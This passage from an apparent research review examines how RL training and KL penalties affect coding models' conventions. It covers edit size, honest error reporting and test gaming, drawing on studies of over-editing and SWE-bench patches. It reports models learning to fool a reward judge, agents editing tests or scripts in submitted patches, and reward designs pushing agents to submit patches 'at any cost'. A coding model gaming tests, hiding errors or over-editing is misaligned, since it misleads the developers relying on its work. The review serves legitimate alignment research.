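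*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, however, the rate at which the agent asks can fall towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to settings where an agent cannot undo its actions.

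*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related but more practical method. It combines several models and either produces an output or abstains, with a risk comparable to that of the safest models in the group. It works only if the safe models' outputs overlap, and the researchers tested it on artificial distributions and image generation, not code.

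*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model cautious instead of the imitator. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty, whereas those trained with the pessimistic one did better without the penalty. A developer worried only about errors in the reward might therefore drop the penalty, but then nothing in the objective would favour a coding convention that the reward leaves out.

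## Training experiments: edit size, test gaming and the KL term

Under a KL penalty, an ideal optimiser keeps small and large passing patches in their original proportions. To test whether real training does the same, researchers need to know how small each patch could have been. They can't tell this from ordinary bug fixes, so Zhu and colleagues broke working code themselves.

### How much models over-edit

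They took 400 Python problems from BigCodeBench, a public collection of tasks with solutions and tests. In each solution they made one or two small changes, such as flipping a comparison or shifting an index by one, and kept the altered version only if it failed the tests. The minimal repair reverses these changes. Half of these repairs change a single token, and none touches more than two lines.

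Their main measure is excess edit distance:

$$E(M) = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

Here $C$ is the broken code, $G$ is the original and $M$ is the model's repair. The distance $d$ is the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. Suppose a broken function has 110 tokens, about the average, and one of them is wrong. The minimal repair has a distance of 1/110, or 0.009. If a model changes 60 tokens and produces a 150-token function, its distance is 0.40 and its excess is 0.39. Zhu and colleagues ignored comments and formatting, and averaged the excess over passing repairs only.

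The measure agrees well with programmers' judgments. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs. When a majority found one repair easier to review, that repair had the lower excess in 94.8% of cases. A reviewer also checked 100 passing repairs with high excess and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and four were unclear.

Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the average excess was 0.195, or about 21 more changed tokens than the repair needed on a function of average length. The next table shows five of the models without extended reasoning. Its last two columns give the results with an added instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible".

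| Model | Pass rate | Excess | Pass rate with instruction | Excess with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 93.2% | 0.056 |
| GLM 5 | 84.0% | 0.097 | 88.2% | 0.041 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.0% | 0.129 | 88.0% | 0.082 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 | 77.0% | 0.210 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 83.5% | 0.157 |

The instruction lowered the excess in all 50 settings, from 0.195 to 0.131 on average, and raised the average pass rate by 2.3 percentage points. Stricter wording lowered the excess more. Telling Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model, to edit at most three lines cut the excess from 0.123 to 0.024 and left the pass rate almost unchanged.

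So these models can make small edits but often don't unless someone asks. This result is equally consistent with two explanations: the models learned the convention from human code and then lost it as a default in reinforcement learning, or their fine-tuning examples taught them to deliver thorough rewrites. Larger models didn't reliably do better, and in one model family the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. Extended reasoning reduced the excess in some models but not in others.

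Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 label 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, which came from five frontier models. A repair could have several labels:

- 64.2% added broad validation, checks or fallbacks
- 63.2% solved the task again instead of patching the existing code
- 34.7% changed outputs or side effects
- 23.6% added features such as extra plots
- 3.2% added backup resources or hardcoded data

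GPT-5.5 had written 213 of these repairs itself. Excluding them lowers the share with defensive additions from 64.2% to 53.0%, which implies about 81% for GPT-5.5's own repairs, so this habit varies a lot between models. Defensive additions affect two of the conventions, because an unrequested fallback makes a patch larger and can hide an error. But the label covers both checks that report bad input and fallbacks that conceal it, so 64.2% is not the rate of swallowed exceptions.

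### Training on test results alone

*QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the conditions the argument assumes. The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder to repair programs in Python and in Verilog, a hardware description language. Before this training, the models created the buggy programs by introducing bugs into correct ones. The first set of runs used GRPO with a reward for correct repairs and a KL coefficient of 0.001. A second set kept these settings and added a penalty for large edits.

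The researchers counted how many attempts passed and how many of those changed no more lines than the reference repair (labeled "minimal" in the table).

| Model and language | Before: passing / minimal | Correctness reward: passing / minimal | With edit penalty: passing / minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 53.8% / 33.7% | 80.5% / 34.3% | 79.1% / 68.0% |
| 7B, Python | 86.3% / 60.7% | 89.8% / 47.4% | 91.2% / 81.6% |
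| 3B, Verilog | 45.9% / 34.1% | 47.9% / 18.6% | 52.6% / 37.4% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4% / 36.7% | 68.4% / 8.5% | 68.7% / 68.1% |

Models trained with the correctness reward alone passed more often but also over-edited more. The larger model's Verilog results changed most, as the share of its passing repairs that were minimal fell from 64% before training to 12% afterwards. This share also fell in the other three rows.

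The formula for the best policy predicts the opposite. When all passing outputs have the same reward, it raises the probability of every one of them, including the minimal ones, for any positive $\beta$. The overall rate of minimal repairs should therefore never fall, yet it fell in three of the four rows. The comparison isn't a strict test of the formula, because the researchers evaluated the models on new problems and used sampling settings that favour probable tokens. Still, these differences would need to have a large effect to explain a drop from 36.7% to 8.5%.

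More likely, the models could not learn to find the correct small repair. To fix a bug in one line, a model has to find the line. Rewriting the function in a familiar way avoids that step and may pass the tests more often, so training reinforces rewriting in general. Ke and colleagues similarly suggest that the model makes large changes to reach a correct solution without locating the error. In one of their examples, a function rounded halves in the wrong direction. The model trained only on correctness rewrote the whole function and introduced new errors, while the model trained with the edit penalty changed two lines.

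The habit also spread to Verilog, although the training covered only Python. After correctness-only training, the rate of minimal repairs in Verilog fell from 36.4% to 10.9%, and the pass rate fell from 57.1% to 48.8%. A policy can therefore lose a convention even where losing it brings no benefit.

These results count against the third premise, at least in its simple form. Tests don't measure edit size, but training on tests still changed it. The larger edits weren't necessary for the higher pass rates, though, because the runs with an edit penalty had similar or higher pass rates with much smaller edits. The larger edits may have been easier to discover.

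The experiment provides less evidence about the fourth premise, because the KL penalty was very weak. With a coefficient of 0.001, even raising a habit's frequency from 1% to 100% lowers the objective by only 0.0046, so a gain of half a percentage point in the pass rate is enough to outweigh that. It is also unclear what the penalty measured. Ke and colleagues describe it as a constraint towards a reference model, but their printed formula measures the distance from the previous version of the policy. Penalizing that distance would slow each step without keeping the policy close to its starting point.

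Zhu and colleagues also ran correctness-only training on the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and got an excess of 0.189. The untrained model's excess was 0.089, but on an easier version of the experiment with only one bug per program. Their best method's score roughly doubled from the easier version (0.024) to the main one (0.050), so the untrained model might well have had an excess near 0.19 on the main one. The result is weak evidence either way about whether the training increased the excess.

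### Rewarding small edits directly

Ke and colleagues' edit penalty was small. In the best run with the larger model on Python, a passing repair lost at most 0.05 of its reward of 1, and only when at least 80% of the attempts at that problem passed. The penalty still worked, probably because of how GRPO scales rewards. If all eight attempts at a problem pass, a pure correctness reward is the same for each, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. With the edit penalty, the rewards might range from 0.95 to just under 1, and dividing by their standard deviation turns this small difference into a full-sized training signal.

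Zhu and colleagues used a much harsher reward:

$$r(M) = \begin{cases} 0.1 - E(M) & \text{if } M \text{ passes the tests} \\ -0.2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under this rule, a passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scores worse than a failed one. They compared reinforcement learning on this reward with three kinds of fine-tuning. The first trained the model to imitate minimal repairs built by a program. The second had the model generate eight repairs per bug and imitate the three smallest that passed. The third, direct preference optimization (DPO), trained the model to prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest.

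The table shows results on 20 kinds of bug that did not appear in training. The last column is the score on LiveCodeBench, a general coding test on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Training method | Pass rate | Excess | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate constructed minimal repairs | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Imitate its own smallest passing repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Prefer its smallest to its largest repair (DPO) | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
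| Reinforcement learning, edit-size reward | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Training the model to imitate the constructed repairs gave a pass rate of 93.2% on familiar kinds of bug, but only half that on new kinds. The tiny excess in the first row was measured only on the repairs that still passed. Reinforcement learning had the best balance and was the only method that did not lower the general coding score.

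The preference for small edits also carried over to real bugs. On Defects4J, a collection of bugs from Java projects, training reduced the four-billion-parameter model's edits from 52 to 35 tokens per repair, although the model solved only 7% of the bugs both before and after training. Training just a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to a frozen model, produces most of the effect, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is more a preference than a new skill.

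The reported settings for these runs include the learning rate and the number of samples but no KL coefficient. The small patches are easy to explain without a KL penalty, since the reward favors them.

In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) had five models write the same Rust functions and then edit their own and each other's versions. The four open models usually changed less in their own code than in another model's, in 14 of 16 pairings, though only seven of these differences were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such pattern. In one case, a model asked to make an unrelated change also renamed `tmp_dir` to `td`. This suggests that models over-edit partly because they move unfamiliar code towards their own style, which would break the conventions of keeping edits small and matching the existing style.

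The researchers then trained Olmo 3 7B, the heaviest editor of the five, with GRPO and a KL coefficient of 0.001. Its reward multiplied a score for building and passing tests by a score for similarity to the old code:

$$R = R_{\mathrm{exec}} \times \frac{1}{1 + 0.33\, D_m / D_h}$$

$D_m$ is roughly the number of characters the model changed times the number of lines it changed, and $D_h$ is the same product for the developer's own edit. The average edit to code written by Qwen fell from 0.54 to 0.20, on a scale where 0 is the smallest edit by any of seven editors and 1 is the largest. The share passing all tests rose slightly, from 16.9% to 19.1%. On tasks that both versions of the model solved, the average edit fell less, from 0.31 to 0.22.

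The trained model also returned the code unchanged in about 20% of cases, which the reward formula helps explain. If the old function still builds and passes the existing tests, returning it unchanged earns about 0.6. A fully correct edit the size of the developer's earns 0.75, but one with three times as many changed characters and lines earns only about 0.25. In such cases, a model that is uncertain of the right edit often does better by leaving the code alone. Zhong and colleagues also found that the model sometimes failed to carry a renamed identifier through a function, even when that was the whole task. It had learned to keep its edits small, as the reward encouraged, but it did not always complete them as a careful programmer would.

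A reward can also compare a patch with one a person wrote. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on bug reports from GitHub and scored each patch from 0 to 1 by its textual similarity to the one the project's developers had merged. A badly formatted answer scored −1. The training ran no tests, but its objective included a KL term. This kind of reward covers edit size, style and error handling together, without anyone having to define them. It also rewards copying any unrelated changes in the developers' patch and gives a lower score to a correct repair that takes a different approach. Wei and colleagues measured how many problems the model solved, but not whether its patches followed the conventions.

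Their early attempts also show how training data can accidentally create an editing habit. At first they showed models only the files that the developers had changed, and the models learned to edit every file they were given. The researchers fixed this by adding relevant files that needed no change.

Fine-tuning can teach models to make small edits without reinforcement learning or a KL penalty. In *PAFT*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,535 pairs of buggy and corrected programs and gave double weight to the tokens that stayed the same. On Defects4J, passing repairs by a DeepSeek model changed 142.9 characters on average before training, 93.5 after ordinary fine-tuning and 80.7 after weighted fine-tuning, though these averages cover slightly different sets of solved bugs. Weighted fine-tuning produced smaller repairs than ordinary fine-tuning in all six combinations of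 model and benchmark, and the pass rate was higher. Raising the weight from two to four made the edits larger again. The decrease after ordinary fine-tuning supports the corpus studies' point that models learn about editing from data that links old code to new.

Instructions were less reliable for these smaller models. Yang and colleagues found that asking for a minimal change did not shrink the average repair, and Zhong and colleagues found that a detailed list of things to leave alone had no consistent effect. The success of a one-sentence instruction with frontier models may depend on how well those models follow instructions in general.

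### Varying or replacing the KL penalty

No published experiment appears to measure edit size, idiomatic style or honest error reporting while changing only the KL coefficient. Ke and colleagues changed the reward and kept the KL penalty fixed, which is the right design for testing a reward but can't isolate the effect of the penalty.

Their repair task would be a good way to test this. Researchers could train the same model with the correctness reward and KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, then count minimal repairs and swallowed exceptions at several points in each run. They would have to compare runs at the same pass rate, because a stronger penalty also slows learning, and a model that has learned less will have changed less. If minimal repairs were no more common in a heavily penalised run than in an unpenalised run stopped at the same pass rate, the penalty would have had no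 more effect than early stopping, as in the 2022 study of reward-model overoptimization.

Outside code, researchers have also changed the penalty through reference resets, which replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy during training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report that resets improved training on a summarisation task. They think resets help by steering the policy towards regions where the reward model is more accurate.

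After each reset, the penalty keeps the policy close to its behavior at that moment, including any bad coding habits it has just picked up. Suppose a model's share of small patches falls from 75% to 60%, then to 45%, then to 30%, with a reset after each step. Each step requires a divergence of at least about 0.05 nats, for a total of 0.15. Measured from the original model, the same change requires at least about 0.45 nats. With enough resets, a policy can move a long way from human habits while staying close to its current reference model.

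Ackermann and colleagues go further and replace the KL penalty altogether. Their objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \gamma\, \lVert \nabla_{\phi}\, \mathbb{E}[r] \rVert^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the new term. The gradient $\nabla_\phi$ measures how steeply the average reward changes as the parameters change, so the new term favours flat regions, where small changes to the model make little difference to the reward. The idea is that exploits tend to sit on narrow peaks. A judge might, for example, give a wrong answer a high score because of some very specific formatting.

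Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that learned to solve school maths problems, with a somewhat larger model as the judge. The judge could see the correct answers, but the small model still learned to fool it, and real performance collapsed as the gradient grew. Adding the gradient term prevented this. They report that their method also did better than a KL penalty in their other experiments, on human preferences and maths. Their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model's tokens are discrete, and it does not rule out flat regions where the reward is wrong.

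That last limitation matters for test gaming because a trick that reliably passes every test could occupy such a flat region. None of the coding experiments above counted test gaming, and they are poorly suited to studying it because a model can repair most of the injected bugs without gaming the tests. Testing whether a KL penalty reduces gaming would require a separate experiment, with hard tasks and tests that the policy can get around.

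Gradient regularisation also removes the reference model from the objective, so, like dropping the penalty outright, it leaves coding conventions unprotected.

### Staying close without a penalty

The KL penalty may not be the reason a convention survives reinforcement learning, because on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own outputs, tends to keep the model close to its starting point even without the penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), whose finding Lambert cites, compared on-policy training with supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning could move a model much further from its starting point for a similar score on the new task, and models that had moved further also forgot more of their earlier abilities.

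The LiveCodeBench scores from Zhu and colleagues fit this account. The model's score fell by 14.9 percentage points when it was trained to imitate constructed repairs, but did not fall with reinforcement learning. Similarly, the model that Wei and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning improved on five kinds of task outside its training, including mathematics, while a version fine-tuned on the same problems got worse on average. Neither result isolates the on-policy effect, because the fine-tuned models also learned from different examples and the training by Wei and colleagues included a KL term.

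On-policy training does not protect every habit either. In the correctness-only runs by Ke and colleagues, the models learned from their own outputs under a weak KL penalty and still lost most of their minimal repairs in Verilog. The two findings are compatible because one habit can change completely while the total divergence, and with it the loss of general abilities, stays small.

Researchers would need on-policy runs without the KL penalty to separate the two explanations. If agents kept the conventions equally well in those runs, the fourth premise would be wrong about the cause, even where the conclusion held.

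### When a penalty towards human behaviour worked

The clearest success for this kind of penalty comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) trained agents through self-play with a KL penalty towards a model that imitated human players. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two of these agents had higher average scores than all other participants who played more than two games. This result is hard to carry over to coding. A Diplomacy agent that ignores human conventions will misjudge the people it plays with and lose games, whereas an oversized patch can still pass a test suite. The Diplomacy agents also had a reference model trained directly on human decisions in the same game, while a coding agent's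 reference model was trained on few records of people deciding what to edit.

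## Training reports: which models are anchored, to what and how strongly

A KL penalty can preserve a convention only if developers train with the penalty, so the fourth premise also has to hold in real training recipes. The relevant details are the starting model for reinforcement learning, the reference model, the KL coefficient β, and whether developers reset the reference model during training.

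Six published recipes give at least some of these details. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, modifies GRPO for long reasoning on maths problems. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) later used parts of DAPO to train a coding agent, as did Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (2025), by Zhan, Deng and colleagues at the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes another coding agent. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cover general-purpose models that also work as coding agents.

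| Recipe | Date | Model at the start of reinforcement learning | KL penalty | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | March 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B, a base model | None | 0 |
| Together AI, DeepSWE | July 2025 | Qwen3-32B, already post-trained | None | 0 |
| Golubev and colleagues | 2025 | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, fine-tuned on its own successful trajectories | None in the objective | 0 |
| Zhan and colleagues, KAT-Coder | October 2025 | A model fine-tuned on over a million examples | Not stated | Not stated |
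| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | A model fine-tuned on the outputs of specialist models | Yes, stronger in some subjects than in others | Not stated |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, specialist models | June 2026 | Models fine-tuned for one field each | Settings close to DeepSeek's earlier ones | Not stated |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, final model | June 2026 | No reinforcement learning on a reward at this stage | KL divergence from more than ten teacher models | Not applicable |

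Three of these six recipes have no reference model. The algorithm descriptions for the other three don't give β, a reset schedule or the exact reference model.

Closed models can be harder to assess. *DAPO* says that OpenAI's blog post on its o1 reasoning model and the DeepSeek-R1 report both conceal key technical details. Without knowing the reference model, β and the form of the penalty, nobody outside a company can tell whether a KL penalty is why its agent writes small patches.

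### Reasons for dropping or keeping the penalty

*DAPO* drops the penalty, which is meant to keep a model close to its starting point while developers train it on human preferences. The paper says this restriction is "not necessary" for a model learning to reason at length, because such a model moves far from its starting point anyway.

This explains why a penalty might hinder long reasoning, but not why the code written after the reasoning should also move away from the starting model. Developers could, in principle, apply the penalty only to that code. The paper also doesn't measure the effect of dropping the penalty. It credits five other changes with raising the score on a mathematics competition from 30 to 50.

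Together AI similarly dropped the KL term so that it would not keep the policy close to the original fine-tuned model. Its modified algorithm learned a simple game faster than GRPO, but dropping the KL term was only one of several changes. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training very long reasoning, follows DAPO in removing the term. The objective in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) has no KL term either.

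DeepSeek kept the KL penalty for at least some subjects. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best strength varies by subject, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. It doesn't give the strength used for code.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to keep the KL penalty. Large training runs often save time by learning from samples produced by a slightly outdated copy of the policy, which can make training unstable. On a number puzzle, two common forms of the penalty with β = 0.005 stabilized runs that were unstable without one. But at that setting, raising a habit's frequency from 1% to 100% lowers the objective by only 0.023, so a penalty strong enough to stabilize training may be too weak to protect a convention.

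None of these reasons has anything to do with coding conventions. The developers judged the penalty by its effect on scores and stability.

### How the implementation changes the penalty

Two recipes with the same β can have very different penalties, because training code only estimates the KL divergence, using the tokens the policy happened to write. For each of these tokens, let $r$ be the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Shah and colleagues compare two common estimators:

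$$K1 = -\ln r, \qquad K3 = r - 1 - \ln r$$

Suppose that at some point in a program, the reference model swallows an exception 5% of the time and the policy does so 50% of the time. When the policy swallows the exception, K1 is 2.30 and K3 is 1.40. When the policy reports it, K1 is −0.64 and K3 is 0.26. Both estimators average 0.83 nats, the true divergence, but K3 varies less from sample to sample.

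Even so, the estimates can affect training differently, because training follows an estimate's gradient rather than its average. The effect also depends on whether developers put the estimate in the reward or in the loss, the quantity that training directly minimises. In the reward, the estimate lowers the score, so the algorithm makes outputs with large estimates less likely. In the loss, the algorithm adjusts the model to shrink the estimate for tokens already sampled.

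| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient; stable training | No effect on average; unstable in some runs |
| K3 | Wrong gradient; partial or complete collapse | Gradient of a different divergence; stable training |

Putting K1 in the loss amounts to having no penalty, because its gradient averages zero over the policy's own outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla \ln \pi(y)] = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

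A report could therefore truthfully list β = 0.1 for a run in which the penalty preserved nothing.

Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. Scores were highest with K1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, the Qwen model trained this way scored 6% higher on maths and 19% higher on science questions, in relative terms, than with K3 in the loss. Lower values of β gave higher scores in both stable versions. This gives developers a reason to choose a small β, but the tests measured only whether answers were correct, so they don't show how a small β affects coding conventions.

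GRPO normally puts K3 in the loss, and this changes which habits the penalty preserves. Shah and colleagues show that K3 in the loss gives the gradient of the forward KL divergence at each token, instead of the reverse KL divergence in the usual objective. Reverse KL increases only slightly when a fairly common good habit disappears (see the section on mathematics).

Suppose the reference model reports an error 30% of the time in some situation, and the policy's rate has fallen to 1%. Before multiplying by β, forward KL pushes the log-odds of reporting back up with a strength of 0.29, compared with 0.04 for reverse KL. GRPO's usual penalty may therefore preserve behaviors that are becoming rare better than its stated objective would.

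However, this push is very irregular, because it comes almost entirely from the one sample in a hundred where the policy reports the error, and that sample gets a weight of 30. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes noisy and unstable training to such oversized weights. It restores the reverse KL gradient by multiplying the estimate by the ratio of the current policy's probability for the token to that of the policy that produced the sample. Going by the formulas, this correction makes training steadier but weakens the pull toward a good habit that is already becoming rare.

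Another estimator, $K2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln r)^2$, has the opposite problem to K3. *KDRL* (2025) notes that when K2 is used in the loss, its average is wrong but its gradient is right. To work out what a recipe's penalty does, readers therefore need to know which estimator it uses and where it is applied, as well as β.

### What limits a policy without a penalty

Even without a KL penalty, clipping limits how fast the policy changes. GRPO and DAPO stop reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set fraction since the start of the current round. *DAPO* raised this limit from the usual 20% to 28% so that rare tokens could become common more quickly. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* explains that this lets training reinforce rare successes, such as a bug fix that passes every test. The higher limit would equally help training reinforce a rare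 way of gaming the tests.

Clipping doesn't tie the policy to its starting point, because each round compares the policy only with its most recent version. If a token's probability rose by 28% each round, it could go from 1% to 85% in 18 rounds, and Golubev and colleagues trained for over 100 rounds. This is roughly the fastest rise that clipping encourages, and a habit that doesn't affect the reward may change much more slowly.

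Other parts of a training recipe can protect a convention or weaken it. DeepSWE's reward is 1 if the patch passes a selection of tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. Together AI found that an agent might fix the bug in its first ten steps and then patch "random files". If the tests still passed, training reinforced the whole session, including the unrelated edits. The researchers therefore excluded sessions that reached a time, length or step limit. They say this prevented or delayed a collapse in training. Excluding these sessions probably also discouraged some unrelated edits, without any KL penalty.

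Golubev and colleagues advise caution with such filters. In their experience, overly long sessions often involve an agent stuck in a loop, and a model that never loses reward for looping may loop more often.

They reduce the reward for long sessions instead. In the first stage of their training, the deduction starts after ten actions and reaches 1 at forty, so a successful session of 25 actions earns 0.5. This discourages aimless work, but it could also discourage an agent from checking its patch. They acknowledge that the pass-or-fail part of the reward encourages the agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when it is unlikely to work. This works against honest error reporting, because an agent that stopped and admitted failure would gain nothing.

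Their prompt covers some of what the reward leaves out by forbidding the agent from changing existing tests and telling it to remove temporary scripts before submitting its work. If the trained agent leaves tests alone, it may be following that instruction rather than a habit kept from pretraining.

### What the reference model imitates

Developers usually take the reference model from a late stage of training, when it has learned from much more than human code.

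The KAT-Coder report describes this mixture in detail. Zhan and colleagues first trained the model on about 20 billion tokens of pull requests, issues, commits and code changes from GitHub, which include recorded edits as well as finished files. In the same stage, they added simulated agent sessions and reasoning written by other models. They then fine-tuned it on more than a million examples covering over 20 programming languages and ten kinds of task, including refactoring. They also collected sessions in which early versions of KAT-Coder worked inside tools such as Claude Code and Cline.

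A reference model taken at that point would combine human editing habits with those of several other models. The report gives the size of the GitHub data but not of the reasoning or simulated sessions, so it is hard to judge how much of the mixture is human.

The next stage of KAT-Coder's training uses a different kind of anchor, reference trajectories. The algorithm corrects the model's trajectories by comparing them with these references, then scores the corrected versions with rule-based tests. Like SWE-RL's reward for resembling the developers' patch, this can transmit habits that nobody has defined. Zhan and colleagues call the reference trajectories "human-validated", so people approved them but may not have written them.

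Golubev and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on its own successful trajectories rather than those of a stronger teacher model. They ran it ten times on each of 7,249 tasks and kept the 6,548 trajectories that passed the tests (about 9%). This resembles the filtered model from the section on mathematics, so even without a KL penalty it should roughly preserve the proportions of good and bad habits among passing patches. The match is inexact because easier tasks supply more of the trajectories. The preserved habits are also those of a model that had already been instruction-tuned.

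On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real GitHub issues, fine-tuning raised the model's score from 11% to 20%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%, so most of the improvement came after fine-tuning, the stage that should have preserved the model's habits.

Together AI first tried starting from versions of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on trajectories from Claude models, but 100 rounds of reinforcement learning didn't improve them, so DeepSWE starts from Qwen3-32B itself. If the fine-tuned versions had worked, a penalty measured from the starting model would have kept the policy close to Claude's way of working, including any over-editing.

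DeepSeek's reference model is even further removed from human code. For *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the company used large-scale reinforcement learning to train specialist models in six fields, including programming and agentic coding. These models then generated training data for the final model, which went through further reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

If the reference model was the checkpoint at the start of that last stage, it largely imitated the specialists, which reinforcement learning had already changed. Any convention the specialists had lost would probably be rare in the reference model's output too, and the penalty would then discourage the policy from recovering it.

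### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own outputs and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns at each step. *DeepSeek-V4* uses this in place of the final stage of reinforcement learning. The student $\pi$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is one of more than ten specialist teachers and $w_i$ is its weight.

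On-policy distillation is closely related to the KL penalty. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows that its reward is the K1 penalty with the sign reversed and a teacher in place of the reference model. But in DeepSeek's formula the divergence is the whole objective, not a deduction from a test reward, so with one teacher the best possible student is an exact copy of that teacher.

*DeepSeek-V4* compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of only the one the student wrote, which makes the gradient less noisy. This should also help with rare habits, because the teacher can reinforce one without the student first producing it by chance.

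The student therefore takes on its teachers' conventions. DeepSeek intends it to learn mainly from the coding specialist on programming tasks and from the mathematics specialist on maths problems. The coding specialist has already had its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the student learns whatever habits remain after that training.

Distilling from a specialist could pass on over-editing. The larger model of Ke and colleagues over-edited more after training on correctness alone, and a student distilled from a specialist like that would learn to over-edit too, even if it had made mostly small repairs before. An ordinary KL penalty keeps the policy near a model from before the current round of reinforcement learning, whereas distillation moves the student towards models that have already been trained with reinforcement learning in that round.

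Distillation could also spread good conventions. If developers trained the coding specialist to prefer small edits, the final model could learn that preference without an edit-size reward of its own. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a reward for tasks that are hard to check automatically, in which the model itself judges the output against written criteria. These criteria could cover readable code or honest reporting, but the report doesn't say whether they do.

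### How well the argument fits current practice

The argument fits the preference training of 2019 to 2022 better than it fits these recipes. It doesn't apply to DAPO, DeepSWE or the agents of Golubev and colleagues, which have no KL penalty. It may apply in part to DeepSeek-V3.2, but without the value of β for coding tasks, nobody can estimate how much protection the penalty gave. DeepSeek-V4 relies heavily on KL divergence, but measures it from specialist models trained by reinforcement learning. These six recipes are a small sample, and closed laboratories may train their models differently.

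Even without a KL penalty, on-policy training may keep a model close to where it started. But the coding agents in the table started reinforcement learning from models already trained on instructions, selected trajectories or other models' outputs. Reinforcement learning could therefore leave a habit unchanged even though human programmers don't have it.

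## Agents' patches compared with developers' patches

If agents keep the convention of small, focused edits, their patches should resemble the ones programmers write for the same tasks. SWE-bench Verified allows a direct comparison because each of its 500 tasks, taken from real Python projects, includes the patch that the project's developers merged. Each task also has tests for checking new solutions.

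### Patch size

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared successful patches from 28 systems on the benchmark's leaderboard with the developers' patches. On average, every system changed more lines than the developers did, and the median system changed 122% more. The median system's patches also scored 44% higher on cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program.

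Each percentage averages the ratios from individual tasks, so a few tasks with short developer fixes can inflate it. If developers fixed a bug in two lines and an agent submitted the same two lines with a 40-line test script, that task would count as 2,000% more lines. One system averaged 15,143% more, and 320 of its 341 successful patches included edits to tests or to scripts that reproduce the bug.

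Patch size also depends heavily on the harness. The next table shows three systems that all ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though Anthropic released two versions of that model.

| Harness | Successful patches | Extra changed lines | Patches with test or reproduction edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 254 | +18% | 0 |
| AutoCodeRover | 231 | +21% | 0 |
| SWE-agent | 168 | +1,009% | 136 |

Agentless has the model find the fault, write a repair and check it, in that fixed order. SWE-agent lets the model explore the repository and run commands as it chooses.

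Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, found a similar split among five agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, both released in 2024. Agents with fixed steps changed an average of 22 to 29 lines per task and freer agents changed between about 100 and 470, compared with about 38 for developers. In one case, an agent wrote 53 lines of layered fallbacks and attribute checks where the developers needed seven lines.

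Small patches are not always a good sign, because some are small only because they are incomplete. On tasks that would take a person one to four hours, developers changed over 100 lines on average and Agentless changed about 30. These averages include failed patches, and Ceka and colleagues saw Agentless repair one faulty location while missing others.

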